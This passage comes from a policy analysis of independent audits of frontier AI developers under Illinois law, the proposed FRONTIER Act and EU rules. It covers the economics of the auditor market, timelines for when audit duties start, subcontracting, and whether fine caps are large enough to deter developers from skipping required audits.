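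Shallow audits appeal to both sides because the developer saves time and money and the auditor can serve more clients. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and propose an accreditation programme with different levels and specialities. Illinois has no such programme, but it requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify with the help of outside specialists. This increases the supply of auditors but leaves the developer to judge whether the specialists are good enough.

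A new audit firm needs time to recover its initial investment. If it spends $3 million building a team and earns $500,000 of profit per audit, it needs six audits to break even. If five firms share ten clients equally, each does two audits a year and breaks even after three years. A firm preparing for Illinois's 2028 start date also risks a change in federal law that makes state audits unnecessary. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs even fewer customers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, estimates that the Act's top group contains roughly five companies.

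The EU's Digital Services Act has already created a comparable market by requiring annual independent audits of the largest online platforms. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with these. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first platform audits, though Holistic AI, a much younger company, audited Wikipedia. Established firms can evidently enter such a market quickly, but this is weak evidence that they could judge a test of biological risk.

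Lawmakers have dealt with the possible shortage in different ways. Illinois gave auditors about 18 months' notice and a fixed date. The EU's code excuses a developer that can't find an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would start the IVO duty one year after the government licenses the first IVO with capacity to take a client. Licensing one small IVO could therefore set the start date for every very large developer, and other IVOs would have a year to get licensed before then.

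If the bill became law in July 2027, officials would have until about the end of that year to write the licensing rules. If they then took six months to license the first IVO, the duty would begin in mid-2029. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another forum post, criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would issue the licences.

Subcontracting could make better use of scarce specialists. The bill would let an IVO pay a biology laboratory or a cybersecurity firm to do part of an assessment, as long as the IVO remained responsible for the whole assessment. The subcontractor wouldn't need its own licence but would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

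Supporters of private verification expect the market to grow if the law creates demand. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than lawmakers can rewrite technical rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from nothing. Five clients seem too few to support much competition. But the paper also warns that a federal testing requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to do the tests, especially if developers may release a model when CAISI misses its deadline.

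Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to assess both frontier models and the products that banks, hospitals and other companies use. This would give evaluators many more customers and make entering the market less risky. It could also draw evaluators away from the most dangerous models.

### Fines and the chance of paying them

A developer that looks only at the money will pay for an audit if skipping it would cost more:

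chance of enforcement × fine > cost of the audit

Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could save $1 million by skipping its first audit, even if it paid the maximum fine. For later audits, the expected fine would exceed the cost of the audit only if the chance of paying the maximum were above 67%.

The next table makes the same comparison for the other rules, assuming a developer skips $2 million of required work for a year.

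| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of the maximum fine that makes skipping unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | none is high enough |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | above 67% |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $365 million | above 0.5% |
| EU AI Act, developer with $50 billion in revenue | $1.5 billion | above 0.13% |

The federal figure is high because the bill would allow a fine of $1 million for each day a violation continues. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 million in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to three-quarters of that revenue. Actual fines are likely to be much lower than these limits.

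Most large developers will probably comply with the Illinois law even though the fine is only $3 million. That is about half an hour of revenue for OpenAI, but the audit costs about the same, and openly ignoring a law it supported could damage its reputation and invite stricter rules. The small fine matters more when a duty is expensive to meet. If complying with a rule required $2 million in tests and a week's delay worth $9.6 million, a developer would save $11.6 million by ignoring it, which is more than the $3 million fine. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh those savings if the chance of paying it were above 0.8%.

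New York City's experience suggests that a mandate with weak enforcement may produce few audits. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, with fines starting at $500. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and the law gives employers considerable discretion over whether their tools are covered, so outsiders can't tell which employers broke it.

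Illinois's law is clearer about who needs an audit, and a missing report will be easy to notice because developers must publish each one. A shallow audit is much harder to detect, especially if the state sees only the redacted report. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials the unredacted reports, but they would still need experts who could recognise a poor one.
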